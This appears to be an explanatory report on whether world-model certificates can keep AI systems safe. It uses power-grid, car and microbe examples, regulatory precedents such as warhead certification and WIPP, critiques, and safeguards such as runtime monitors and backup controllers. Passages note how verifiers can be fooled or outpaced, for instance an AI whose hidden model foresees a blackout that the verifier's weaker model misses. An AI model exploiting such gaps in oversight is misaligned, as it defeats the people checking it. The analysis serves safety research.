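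The power grid's world model allows for swings of up to 80 megawatts. Suppose no swing in ten years of records exceeded 60. The new AI controller finds cheaper ways to send power, so the price drops whenever the verifier approves a large order. The owners of 60,000 home batteries have set them to charge at 2 kilowatts each when the price drops, which adds 120 megawatts. With 700 megawatts already on the line and an order for 200 more, the load reaches 1,020 megawatts and exceeds the limit. The 80-megawatt bound held for every hour in the records, but it failed here because approving the order caused the batteries to charge.

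Other AI systems can cause the same problem without any change in human behaviour. Suppose two neighbouring regions share a line with 100 megawatts to spare. Each region's controller has a world model fitted before the other controller existed, and each proves that sending 80 megawatts is safe. Together they send 160 megawatts, which exceeds the line's spare capacity. Each proof is correct relative to its own model, but neither model includes the other controller.

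Attackers react too, because they can see which orders the verifier approves. A lack of attacks before deployment is therefore little evidence that there will be none afterward.

All this weakens a validation score. Tests from before the controller went into service may closely match later conditions for cable heating but not for customer behaviour, so they might not support a PCMM score of 3. An assessor would need to record whether each dataset came from before or after deployment, and what the controller was allowed to do at the time.

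Records collected after deployment can also mislead, because they contain outcomes only for approved orders. When the verifier rejects an order, nobody finds out whether it would have overloaded the line. The records can therefore reveal wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. If the grid has no overloads, the model may be accurate, or it may be so pessimistic that the verifier rejects every risky order.

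### Can engineers model the response?

The most direct remedy is to include people's reactions in the world model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention, like giving a patient a drug. In the linear example, the company needs only one experiment to find b. If the load rises by 10 with no forecast and by 15 with a forecast of 10, then b is 0.5, and the company can directly calculate the stable forecast, 10/(1 − b) = 20.

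But the answer can be very sensitive to b. The stable forecast is 100 if b is 0.90 and 200 if b is 0.95. The company also has to vary its forecasts for reasons unrelated to demand. If it always forecasts high loads on cold days, it can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the cold. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes. It also cites research in which simply updating a model on data it had influenced made it worse.

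Experiments like these measure how people react now. After Lucas's critique, many economists tried to model the preferences and technologies that shape people's reactions, hoping these would stay the same under a new policy. This strategy is reasonable for household batteries, whose owners want cheap power. It is much harder to apply when reactions depend on public trust or on what other AI systems have learned.

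### Allowing for any response within a set

If engineers can't predict the response, they may be able to bound it, as nondeterministic models of human behaviour do. If b is between −0.5 and 0.5, a published forecast of 10 megawatts leads to a rise of 5 to 15. A verifier can check that whole range without knowing b. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) develops a version of this for probabilities, using a set of distributions around the data that each decision produces.

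This fits guaranteed-safe AI best, because it doesn't require people to behave in the most likely way or settle into a stable pattern. But past reactions are a poor source for the bound. If b is really −1.5, the outcome is −5, far outside the range. The equipment's capacity is a better source, as it was with the wind farms. Together the batteries can add at most 120 megawatts, so the model can allow for those 120 plus the 80 for other swings, until people install more batteries.

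A bound on reactions should also cover how people respond to the controller's policy as well as to its individual orders. For example, factory owners who come to expect a very reliable grid might get rid of their own generators. The next blackout would then do more damage, even though no single order would have caused the owners to do this.

### Is a stable model safe enough?

Developers might instead refit the model until it stops changing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews many algorithms for this, including some for several AI systems that influence each other. Stability is useful because the latest data no longer contradict the model, as they did each time the electricity company refitted.

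Reaching a stable model may be dangerous, though, because people have to act on the wrong models along the way. With b at 0.5, the first three published forecasts are too low by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 megawatts. Those errors would be harmless on a real grid, but errors 100 times larger could cause a blackout before the model settled. A stable model also has the lowest average error only on the data it produces, while a safety guarantee needs a limit on each outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data gives developers no reason to change the model. The radiotherapy model would be stable if the hospital refitted it to 60% and 20% survival and kept the same cutoff. The refitted model would be accurate, but the hospital would still withhold treatment from the patients who need it.

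### Deploying in stages

The remaining option is to let the AI system act on a small scale, compare the model's predictions with what happens, and expand its use only if the predictions still hold. Of these remedies, only this one produces data on how people react to the actual system. It can also limit the damage if the model is wrong.

A successful trial doesn't guarantee a successful full deployment, because reactions can grow with the number of people involved. Take the case where b is −1.5, and suppose only a share s of customers see the forecast and their reaction is proportional to their numbers. The load is then

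y = 10 − 1.5sθ.

With 20% of customers, refitting gives forecasts of 10, 7, 7.9 and 7.63, which quickly settle near 7.7. With 60%, they still settle, but slowly. Above two-thirds, they diverge. A company that checked only whether its forecasts were becoming accurate would be encouraged at every stage up to 60%. If it also measured how strongly customers reacted at each stage, it could see the effect strengthen from −0.3 at 20% to −0.9 at 60%, and could stop there.

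*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this gap between a trial and a full release. For example, a navigation company might test new route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the drivers in the trial make the predictions come true and the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves limits on how large the resulting error can be, assuming that reactions have no sudden jumps. These limits depend on the number of people in the trial and the share who changed their behaviour. The more a model changes people's lives, the less its developers can learn from the trial about everyone else. In the paper's application to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the limits became looser as job centres used the predictions to send more people to training.

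Trials can also end too soon. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that different groups learn about a model and adapt at different speeds, so the data can keep shifting even if nobody changes the model. Battery owners might respond to a new price within minutes, while manufacturers might take years to respond by building factories where power has become cheap. Each expansion should therefore wait for the slower reactions, and monitoring has to continue after the final expansion.

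On some grids, operators could run the kind of randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, using the AI controller in ten randomly chosen regions and keeping human control in ten others. They would quickly see any effect on prices or minor overloads. But if each region normally has a major blackout once every ten years, the operators should expect only one per group in a year-long trial. Even if the controller doubled the rate, they couldn't distinguish the result from chance. For an engineered microbe that might spread, even the smallest stage of a trial could be irreversible.

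### Systems that react and systems that don't

Staged deployment and repeated validation are most needed for the parts of the world that react to being predicted. In their tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) contrast social prediction with astronomy, where forecasters describe regularities in nature. An eclipse happens at the same time whether or not anyone forecasts it.

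Physical systems respond to actions. A cable, for example, gets hotter when the controller sends more power through it. But how much it heats doesn't depend on whether a human or an AI system gave the order, or on what anyone expected. Laboratory tests of the cable therefore remain valid after deployment, within the conditions they covered.

Systems other than people can also react to actions based on a model. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic without knowing anything about the doctors' policy, so data from the drug's first year may be misleading in its tenth. Software reacts too, as the home batteries did. A forecast about nature can also affect nature through people, as when climate forecasts influence policies that affect the future climate.

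In a world model of a power grid, engineers could mark each assumption by whether anything that might break it can adapt to the controller. An assumption about how a cable heats up would keep its validation score until someone changed the cable, but an assumed limit on demand swings would lose its score whenever the controller gained new powers, the pricing rules changed, or another AI system joined the grid.

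## When have regulators relied on models for conditions that could not be tested?

Governments have relied on models for conditions that could not be tested when assessing nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, buried radioactive waste and automatic insulin pumps. In each case they also had other evidence, and they used the model to answer a narrow question about something that changed little. They would usually have neither advantage when assessing an AI system that may propose any action.

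### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Every year, the directors of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, must report whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), the directors had certified every weapon type each year since 1997. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2026 that the country still maintains its weapons without explosive tests.

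Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Engineers divide the explosion into stages. For each stage, they compare the margin, M, which is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure, with the total uncertainty, U. The National Research Council, which reviewed the method at the request of Congress, illustrates it with a detonator. The detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. So

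M/U = (150 − 100)/(10 + 5) ≈ 3.3.

Even in the worst case, the detonator gets 140 volts and needs 105.

A ratio above 1 means that the worst case is still acceptable, which is all that the verifier checked for the power grid. The ratio there was 1.25, with a margin of 100 megawatts and swings of up to 80. For a new warhead, the council suggests aiming for ratios above about 3. A ratio of 3 for the grid would have required a margin of 240 megawatts, so the controller could have sent only 60 megawatts instead of 200. But the line would have survived the storm that added 150 megawatts, even though the model didn't include such a storm.

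The same ratio can correspond to very different probabilities of failure, depending on how the uncertainties are defined. When the council carried out its review, the laboratories hadn't agreed whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. Suppose both errors in the detonator example are independent and normally distributed. With the same ratio of 3.3, the detonator fails about four times in a million if 5 and 10 volts are one standard deviation each, and about twice in ten billion billion if they are two.

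### What the review found

The main conclusion of the National Research Council's review, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, was that the method is "sound and valuable" but can't certify a warhead on its own. Certification also depends on inspections of ageing weapons, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, old test results and the judgement of experienced designers. The military also test-flies the warheads in bombs and missiles, with their nuclear material removed or replaced.

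The simulations had serious weaknesses. They left out some physical processes and treated others crudely. Where scientists didn't understand the physics in detail, they used four adjustable "knobs", set so that the results matched past explosions. The laboratories didn't estimate the numerical errors that come from dividing space and time into small steps. The council also found no clear way to estimate how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment nobody had done yet.

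On the PCMM, unknown numerical errors mean a score of 0 for solution verification, which limits the validation score to 2. The knobs would also have weakened the profile. Pilch (2006), in *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability*, used a Sandia model with similar knobs as an example of low physics fidelity. So the best-known case of certification by simulation probably went ahead with a mediocre maturity profile. The certification was defensible mostly because of the margins and the record of real explosions, which are outside the profile.

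The council also asked the laboratories to separate two kinds of doubt. If 10% of warheads are faulty because of manufacturing variations, using two raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. But if there is a 10% chance that scientists have misjudged a property of the material, all the warheads may fail together, so using a second one doesn't help. Doubt about whether a world model is sound is of the second kind.

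### How far can a design move from the tests?

The United States has records of about 1,200 nuclear tests, but only a small fraction bear directly on any one design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, engineers rebuild ageing components as closely as possible to the original specifications so that warheads stay close to the designs that were tested.

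That programme would have gone further by putting a new warhead into service without testing it. Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* recounts that the government chose Livermore's cautious design, based on tested weapons, over a more original, untested one from Los Alamos. Congress then refused to fund the programme.

The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* accepted that a new warhead design could in principle be certified without explosive tests, but only if it was "close" to tested ones. It preferred a design between two successfully tested ones to a design beyond them. It said that the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness and that it couldn't offer one. Closeness depends on direction as well as distance, because a small change towards a point of failure is worse than a large change away from it. Adding plutonium, for example, can increase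 the margin for the explosion's power while reducing the margin for safety in an accident.

The Hiroshima bomb is a precedent for relying more boldly on models. The United States used it without having tested the design, and its designers had predicted the yield to within a factor of two. But an error of that size would be too large for a grid controller with a 10% margin.

Even an unchanged weapon design needs continuing research, because plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages itself. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found gradual changes that do not call the weapons' present performance into question. But JASON thought reliable predictions of later effects would require more experiments. It described some statistical analyses of old data as risky and wanted outside experts to review them rigorously. The government requested $4.57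 billion in fiscal 2027 for the research programme that includes certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That money supports judgements about a handful of designs, whereas a grid controller might need a judgement every minute.

### A salt mine and 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico stores waste from weapons production in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The waste contains plutonium and will be dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified that WIPP met a standard covering the next 10,000 years, and the first waste arrived in 1999.

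The standard sets a release limit for each radioactive substance. To combine them, analysts divide each predicted release by its limit and add the results:

R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + …

If 50% of the permitted amount of one substance escapes and 30% of the permitted amount of another, R is 0.8. Over the whole 10,000 years, the chance that R exceeds 1 must be below one in 10, and the chance that it exceeds 10 must be below one in 1,000.

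These probabilities are far less strict than aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. The EPA could accept them because the possible harm was limited. It had based its limits on a target of no more than about 1,000 extra cancer deaths over the 10,000 years, for a repository holding 100,000 tonnes of spent reactor fuel. It also stated that nobody could prove how a repository would perform over such a period, and asked for a "reasonable expectation" instead of proof.

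The model, called a performance assessment, simulated thousands of possible futures. Nearly all the releases it predicted came from people drilling into the waste while looking for oil or gas. Nobody can forecast drilling for 10,000 years, so the EPA required the model to assume that drilling would continue at the average rate of the past century. The rate has since risen sharply because of a local oil boom. WIPP isn't a precedent for predicting human behaviour, because the regulator set the drilling rate by rule.

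The case for the site relied heavily on evidence from outside the model. The salt is about 250 million years old and would have dissolved if much water had flowed through it. It also creeps, which scientists could measure in the mine, so it will slowly close around the waste. New Mexico had an independent group of scientists to review the project, and the EPA has to reconsider the certificate every five years.

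In 2014 a waste drum burst underground at WIPP because workers elsewhere had packed it with an unsuitable cat litter. Some radioactive material reached the surface, and the site closed for almost three years. The performance assessment was about the repository after sealing, so the accident didn't refute it. But anyone who took the certificate to mean that WIPP was safe in general would have been wrong within 16 years of certification.

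### The dispute over Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada was supposed to hold spent fuel from power stations. The EPA first set a 10,000-year standard there too, but a court struck it down in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had found that the highest doses might come much later and that scientists could assess the site for about a million years. The EPA then extended the standard to a million years.

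In its 2008 licence application, the Department of Energy calculated that the average dose to someone living nearby would peak at about 2 millirem a year, compared with a limit of 100. Critics disputed how reliable the calculation was. The waste containers would be made of a nickel alloy that corrodes very slowly, but much of the evidence for this came from samples exposed for about five years. A million-year prediction covers a period 200,000 times as long. Slow, uniform corrosion might continue at the same rate, but five years of tests could easily miss a process that takes centuries to begin.

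Scientists also disagreed about how quickly water could reach the planned tunnels. In the 1990s, researchers sampling at tunnel depth found traces of chlorine-36 from nuclear bomb tests, which implied that some water had travelled there within about 50 years. A later study couldn't reproduce the finding. In 2002 a federal review board called the technical basis for the department's performance estimates "weak to moderate". In 2005 the department disclosed emails in which government scientists seemed to discuss making up quality records for their work on water flow. The department had Sandia redo that part of the model. A maturity assessment that relied on such records could have given the work a high score.

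Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 2014 that the assessment met the requirements for the period after closure. By then the government had abandoned the project and the hearings on Nevada's more than 200 objections had stopped, so nobody has settled whether the assessment was good enough. The department had to predict a hundred times further ahead than it did for WIPP, in rock that lets water through. It also relied more on man-made barriers and faced firm opposition from the state government.

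### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much insulin can lower it so far that they lose consciousness. An artificial pancreas measures glucose and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Developers used to test its controller on animals before trying it on people.

On 18 January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. The first approval of a human trial based entirely on simulated testing came that April, according to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Each patient is a different set of numbers in the same equations for how the body handles meals, glucose and insulin.

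This decision relied on the model much less than its fame suggests, because the simulator replaced only animal tests and human trials were still required. If the simulator wrongly passed a controller, the next step was a small trial in which doctors could watch the patients and give them sugar.

The evidence behind the first version was also fairly thin. Its developers had fitted the model to data from 204 healthy people. To simulate patients with diabetes, they kept the variation between individuals and changed some of the averages, for example by assuming that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults. Visentin began doctoral work on the simulator after the FDA had accepted it, and writes that nobody had validated it against clinical data at that point.

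Later data showed that the 2008 version of the simulator was poor at describing low glucose, where accuracy mattered most (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). When glucose falls below a certain level, insulin's effect unexpectedly grows, which pushes glucose lower still. The body may also release glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose again. The 2008 version left out both effects. The developers added them in 2013 and lowered the simulated patients' typical resting glucose from 140 to 120 milligrams per decilitre to match what they had seen in trials.

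A related method from Virginia has since had a more direct test. It doesn't use the 2008 virtual patients, so the result doesn't show that they were accurate. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* compares simulated results with a randomised trial. With a partly automatic controller, the simulation predicted that patients would spend 84.89% of the time in the target range, and they spent 84.31%. With a fully automatic one, the figures were 76.58% and 77.41%. But the simulation failed the test for time spent below the range, which means that the researchers couldn't show that the simulated and real figures were close enough, not that they were far apart. Low glucose, which can kill someone quickly, was again the difficult part.

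### What the successes have in common

The certified cases share several conditions, though none fully meets all of them. The last column applies the same conditions to an AI system that may take any action it can prove safe.

| Condition | Warheads | WIPP | Diabetes simulator | Open-ended AI actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | Mostly, apart from the four knobs | Yes for salt, but drilling is set by rule | Good for meals, weak for low glucose | For some actions only |
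| Fixed design | Parts rebuilt to the original specifications | One site, one class of waste | Same body model for every controller | A new action each time |
| Bounded question | Will this weapon work as intended? | Will releases stay within the limits? | Is this controller ready for a human trial? | Is this action safe? |
| Large margins | Ratios above about 3 sought for new designs | Predicted releases well below the limits | Little in the model, but doctors stand by | Often small, because optimisers use them up |
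| Full-scale data | About 1,200 nuclear tests | Ancient salt, but no ancient repository | Human trials, mostly after acceptance | None for new actions |
| Independent review | Rival laboratories and outside experts | EPA and state scientists | FDA | Possible if reviewers understand the action |
| Chance to correct | Yearly assessment | Review every five years | Doctors can stop the trial | None if the harm is irreversible |

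Warhead designers can make a weapon heavier than necessary to gain a margin, but an AI controller that looks for the cheapest order the verifier will pass tends to end up close to the limit. People could require a margin-to-uncertainty ratio (M/U) of 3 for every order, as with the 60 megawatts on the power line. But the estimate of U depends on how well the engineers understand what could go wrong, and for an engineered microbe they may not know which quantity needs a margin.

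Independent review would also be harder for an AI system's proposals. The U.S. Code requires the weapons laboratories to have teams that challenge their assessments. Such a team can use its own simulations and decades of experience with the same few designs. Reviewers would have no comparable experience if each of the AI system's proposals was new.

A power grid fares better than the case in the last column, especially if its controller is allowed to send only one type of command. These cases include no precedent for the combination of new actions, unlimited scope and irreversible harm.

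### What counts as success?

The US has not exploded a stockpiled warhead since testing stopped, so the yearly certificates have never been checked against a detonation. WIPP has been open for 27 years, but its performance assessment covers the 10,000 years after workers seal it, which have not begun. In either case, the record so far could look the same even if regulators had accepted a badly wrong model.

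Neither a regulator's acceptance of a model nor its wide use is good evidence that the model is accurate. By 2013, researchers in 32 academic groups had used the first diabetes simulator, and 63 journal articles had presented its results, despite its weakness at low glucose throughout that time. The simulator is also the only one of these models whose main predictions could soon be compared with the real event many times, and people found an important error within about five years. This doesn't mean that the other models contain errors of the same size, but it is a reason not to treat their clean records as proof of accuracy.

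A more useful record would list the smaller predictions that came true or failed. Scientists can predict how fast salt will close a tunnel, or how a piece of old plutonium will behave under pressure, and then measure it. If they write down each prediction beforehand and record the failures too, they learn something about the model's parts. They still have to argue that the parts will behave the same way together. The weapons laboratories can check that argument against past nuclear tests, but the builders of a world model for new kinds of action have no comparable tests to use.

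### Is refusing safer?

Supporters of certification by model can reply that society already accepts judgements like these, and that refusing them also carries risks. The alternative to certifying WIPP was to leave its waste in temporary stores near the surface. Because the Yucca Mountain project stalled, spent fuel remains at power stations across the country, where people have to look after it. People with diabetes who wait for a better simulator have to keep adjusting their insulin by hand, and they sometimes get it wrong.

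Nuclear testing is a current example. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion over whether this meant explosions. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up in nuclear knowledge. A government that tested instead of relying on models would learn more about its own warheads but might end up less secure. The fiscal 2027 budget request had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

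The reply is right that a regulator should compare the risk of using the model with the risk of doing without it. This comparison can justify acting on weak evidence only when the alternative is bad, and it doesn't make the evidence stronger. The grid already has human operators, so rejecting the AI controller would mostly mean more expensive electricity.

Suppose that waiting another year for better evidence before releasing the microbe that eats plastic waste would lead to 10,000 deaths, but would remove the risk that a mistaken release kills all eight billion people. Releasing it now would lead to fewer expected deaths if that risk were below one in 800,000. The harm from waiting could therefore justify a release if it were large enough, but someone would first have to support such a low estimate of the risk for an organism that nobody has ever released.

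## In which domains, and with what safeguards, could a certificate hold?

A certificate could hold for software, hardware and some engineered physical systems, if people keep the AI system within tested conditions and can stop it safely when an assumption fails. Biology and societies are much worse candidates, because people can check far less of any model of them. Researchers disagree about how much such models could improve.

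### Three replies to "the world is too complex"

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that nobody could build an accurate enough world model.

They first reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. This works for doubts the builders know they have, but not for events nobody had thought of, such as the storm that added 150 megawatts to the power line. The builders could add a general allowance for such surprises, but this allowance would limit the guarantee, as any doubt about the whole model does.

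The second reply is that in many scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system reliably carries out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

Even if that is right, it matters who has the accurate model. The AI system might have it in neural network weights that people can't read, while the verifier has to use a model that people can inspect. If people ask the AI system to write its model down, they need a reason to believe it has left nothing out. Otherwise the system might correctly predict that an order will cause a blackout, while the verifier proves from the engineers' weaker model that the order is safe.

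An attacker also needs to know less than a verifier. The attacker has to find only one weakness, while a verifier who wants to guarantee that no attack can succeed has to know about all of them. The attacker can also be wrong about the system and try another attack when one fails. An attack plan doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous. A plan that causes a blackout one time in ten is a serious threat, even though a model that is right that rarely would be useless for a proof.

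The third reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world. If no model is good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This is a fair answer to anyone who promises an equally strong guarantee by other means. But some strategies assume much less than others. A relay that disconnects a line when the measured load reaches 1,000 megawatts protects the cable without any forecast of wind or demand. Its owners only have to assume that the sensor and the switch work, which they can test every month. (Customers may lose power when the relay trips, so it protects the cable better than it protects them.)

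### The critics and the published replies

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs about AI can cover only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the landing computer's software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

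Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. This is the argument for bounding models. It also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions, because a model can allow for a range of them.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a crude model can be useful when a misjudged bounce only loses a point, but a certificate requires more than that.

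The disagreement is sharpest over biology. According to Ammann, Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that a guarantee against infection needs much less. Scientists could check every pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any would let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell surface with a radius of only 100 nanometres. The test would err on the side of caution, as a bounding model should, because it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

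Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and likens the biology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress. Even a perfect version of Ammann's test would cover only viruses that enter human cells, so the microbe that eats plastic waste could pass it and still destroy crops.

Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, said in a comment on Ammann's reply that the plan for DNA synthesis machines was more modest. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much easier, since software can compare a sequence with a list. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and an AI system's new designs would have to wait for the board's approval.

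In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds also complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on powerful AI in general when asked why it matters.

This is a strong objection, and Ammann concedes much of it. Ammann thinks the approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Chatbots are a poor fit, and so are problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann replies that narrow certificates could still matter because they could protect the infrastructure that criminals or a rogue AI would attack. That is a good reason to build them, but a secure water supply doesn't show that an AI system's actions elsewhere are safe.

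Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but thought it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof about a world model applies only while the model's assumptions hold. Monitoring is one way to find out that they no longer do.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models, and thought that AI capable of building the models might arrive too late for those models to be used to control it. Ammann hoped that narrow AI assistants would help experts write models that people could still audit. AI agents wrote a copy of Python's functions in Lean, which supports Ammann, but people can test that copy far more easily than a model of a cell.

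### What ARIA changed, and why

ARIA, the British research agency, changed the direction of its £59 million programme on these ideas between November 2025 and May 2026. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains the first change. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, stopped the selection because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. The £18 million set aside for this work went instead to open-source software that helps AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs.

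Ammann's programme also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, though existing projects continued. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann. In May, Ammann's thesis made cybersecurity the initial focus of the programme's applications, and the programme has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

Dalrymple gave speed as one reason to work on software. If AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and people get feedback much faster in information technology than elsewhere. Ammann points to the urgent need for better defences as AI becomes more capable of cyberattacks.

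Another reason was political. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a program that checks its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme had also hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope was false. It therefore focuses on making society more resilient.

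None of these reasons is that world models of physical systems proved infeasible, so the change is not evidence against them. ARIA described its conviction in the programme's vision as "unchanged", and Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the programme, which ends in late 2027, will probably produce less evidence about such models than it would have under the original plan.

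### How far can people check the model?

The table ranks domains from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Domain | What people can check | What the model may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Every instruction, and huge numbers of test runs | Unusual uses, wrong settings, faults in the machine |
| Hardware | The design, and many copies of each chip | Manufacturing defects, tampering, physical leaks of information |
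| Engineered physical systems | Parts in a laboratory, and years of records | Rare weather, wear, the people who use the system |
| Biology | Some processes in isolation | Unknown mechanisms, evolution |
| Societies | Past behaviour under past policies | Reactions to the AI system itself |

Software comes first because people wrote it and can run it as often as they like. A May 2026 call for proposals from Ammann's programme argues that attacks made only by sending data to code are bounded, so defenders could in principle describe all of them. The call excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks of information. It estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing or suppliers account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the cost.

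Under the call, some proofs are also expected to rest on incomplete specifications or on assumptions that fail in use. A separate team therefore spends one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break the systems that the other teams have proved secure.

Hardware is harder to certify because makers typically describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, and ambiguities emerge when two versions of the processor behave differently. Buyers also need to know that the machine they receive is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware for this.

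In engineered physical systems, designers can choose materials and safety margins so that simple physics applies. Nobody designed a living cell, so biologists have no specification to compare a model with. Societies are the hardest case because people can react to the model. Modelling large groups helps a little, since the total demand of a million households is easier to predict than the demand of one.

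A single system can depend on several of these domains. A power grid, for example, contains software, cables and customers. A certificate is only as trustworthy as the weakest assumption it needs. Engineers can sometimes avoid that assumption by choosing a more modest specification, such as a cap on the size of each order the controller issues, which they can prove by checking the controller's software alone.

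### Staying within tested conditions

The specification can require the system to stay in its validation domain, where people have compared the model with observations. The grid's controller can follow this rule for things it controls, such as the size of its orders. But it can't prevent a storm, so for the weather the rule has to require the controller to hand over control in time.

Suppose the engineers' records include winds of up to 110 km/h, and human operators need 20 minutes to take over. If the wind never rises by more than 15 km/h in 20 minutes, the controller should hand over at 95 km/h. The 15 km/h limit is another assumption about the weather that the engineers have to validate. They also have to restrict the combinations of conditions in which the controller operates, since the records contain no strong winds during hard frosts.

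### Watching for a broken assumption

A runtime monitor compares observations with the model while the system is working. In the example of the order that brought the line to 900 megawatts, the model allows swings of up to 80, so its maximum is 980. If the storm adds 150 megawatts at a steady rate over the hour, the load passes that maximum after 32 minutes and the line's limit of 1,000 after 40, so the operators have eight minutes from the monitor's warning to reduce the load. If the storm adds the same amount in five minutes, they have 40 seconds.

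A monitor can also miss the problem, because it compares only what the sensors measure. If ice is building up on the line and no sensor weighs it, the load may look normal until the line falls.

Making the monitor more sensitive gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. With a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each minute, the controller would lose control of the grid to a false alarm about once a week.

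### A backup that can still recover

The monitor needs a safe fallback. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier has to prove only that the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over within the next few steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

Take the car from the earlier braking example, which travels at 20 m/s towards a barrier and can stop within 68 metres unless the road is icy. This time it has an AI driver and a backup that only brakes. Every second, the verifier checks where the car could be two seconds later:

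- At 120 metres from the barrier, the car would be 80 metres away after two seconds. The backup could still stop it, so the AI keeps driving.
- At 100 metres, it would be 60 metres away after two seconds, which is too close. The backup therefore takes over one second later, at 80 metres, and stops the car with at least 12 metres to spare.

The verifier only has to check what the AI will do over the next two seconds at most. This partly answers Dickson's objection that guarantees would cover only very short periods, because a short guarantee is enough if the system renews it every second and always has a safe fallback.

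But the backup depends on the model too. On ice, a car that starts braking at 80 metres hits the barrier at about 56 km/h. The monitor might detect the ice as soon as the wheels slip, but switching to the backup wouldn't help, because the backup relies on the assumption that has just failed. The backup's proof should therefore use weaker assumptions than the AI's. If the designers allow for ice, the backup has to start braking at least 204 metres from the barrier.

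### When should the certificate end?

A certificate also has to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Ammann quotes a suggestion from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they have verified it again (in the AI-safety sense). This is better than a certificate that lasts until someone cancels it, because the system stops normal operation if everyone forgets about the certificate.

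Some assumptions can fail before the period ends. The certificate should list each one, with the observation that would refute it and the person who must then act. For the grid, the list might include "no new wind farm has joined this line" and "no other AI controller uses it". The grid company could check both against its register of connections and withdraw permission automatically when the register changes.

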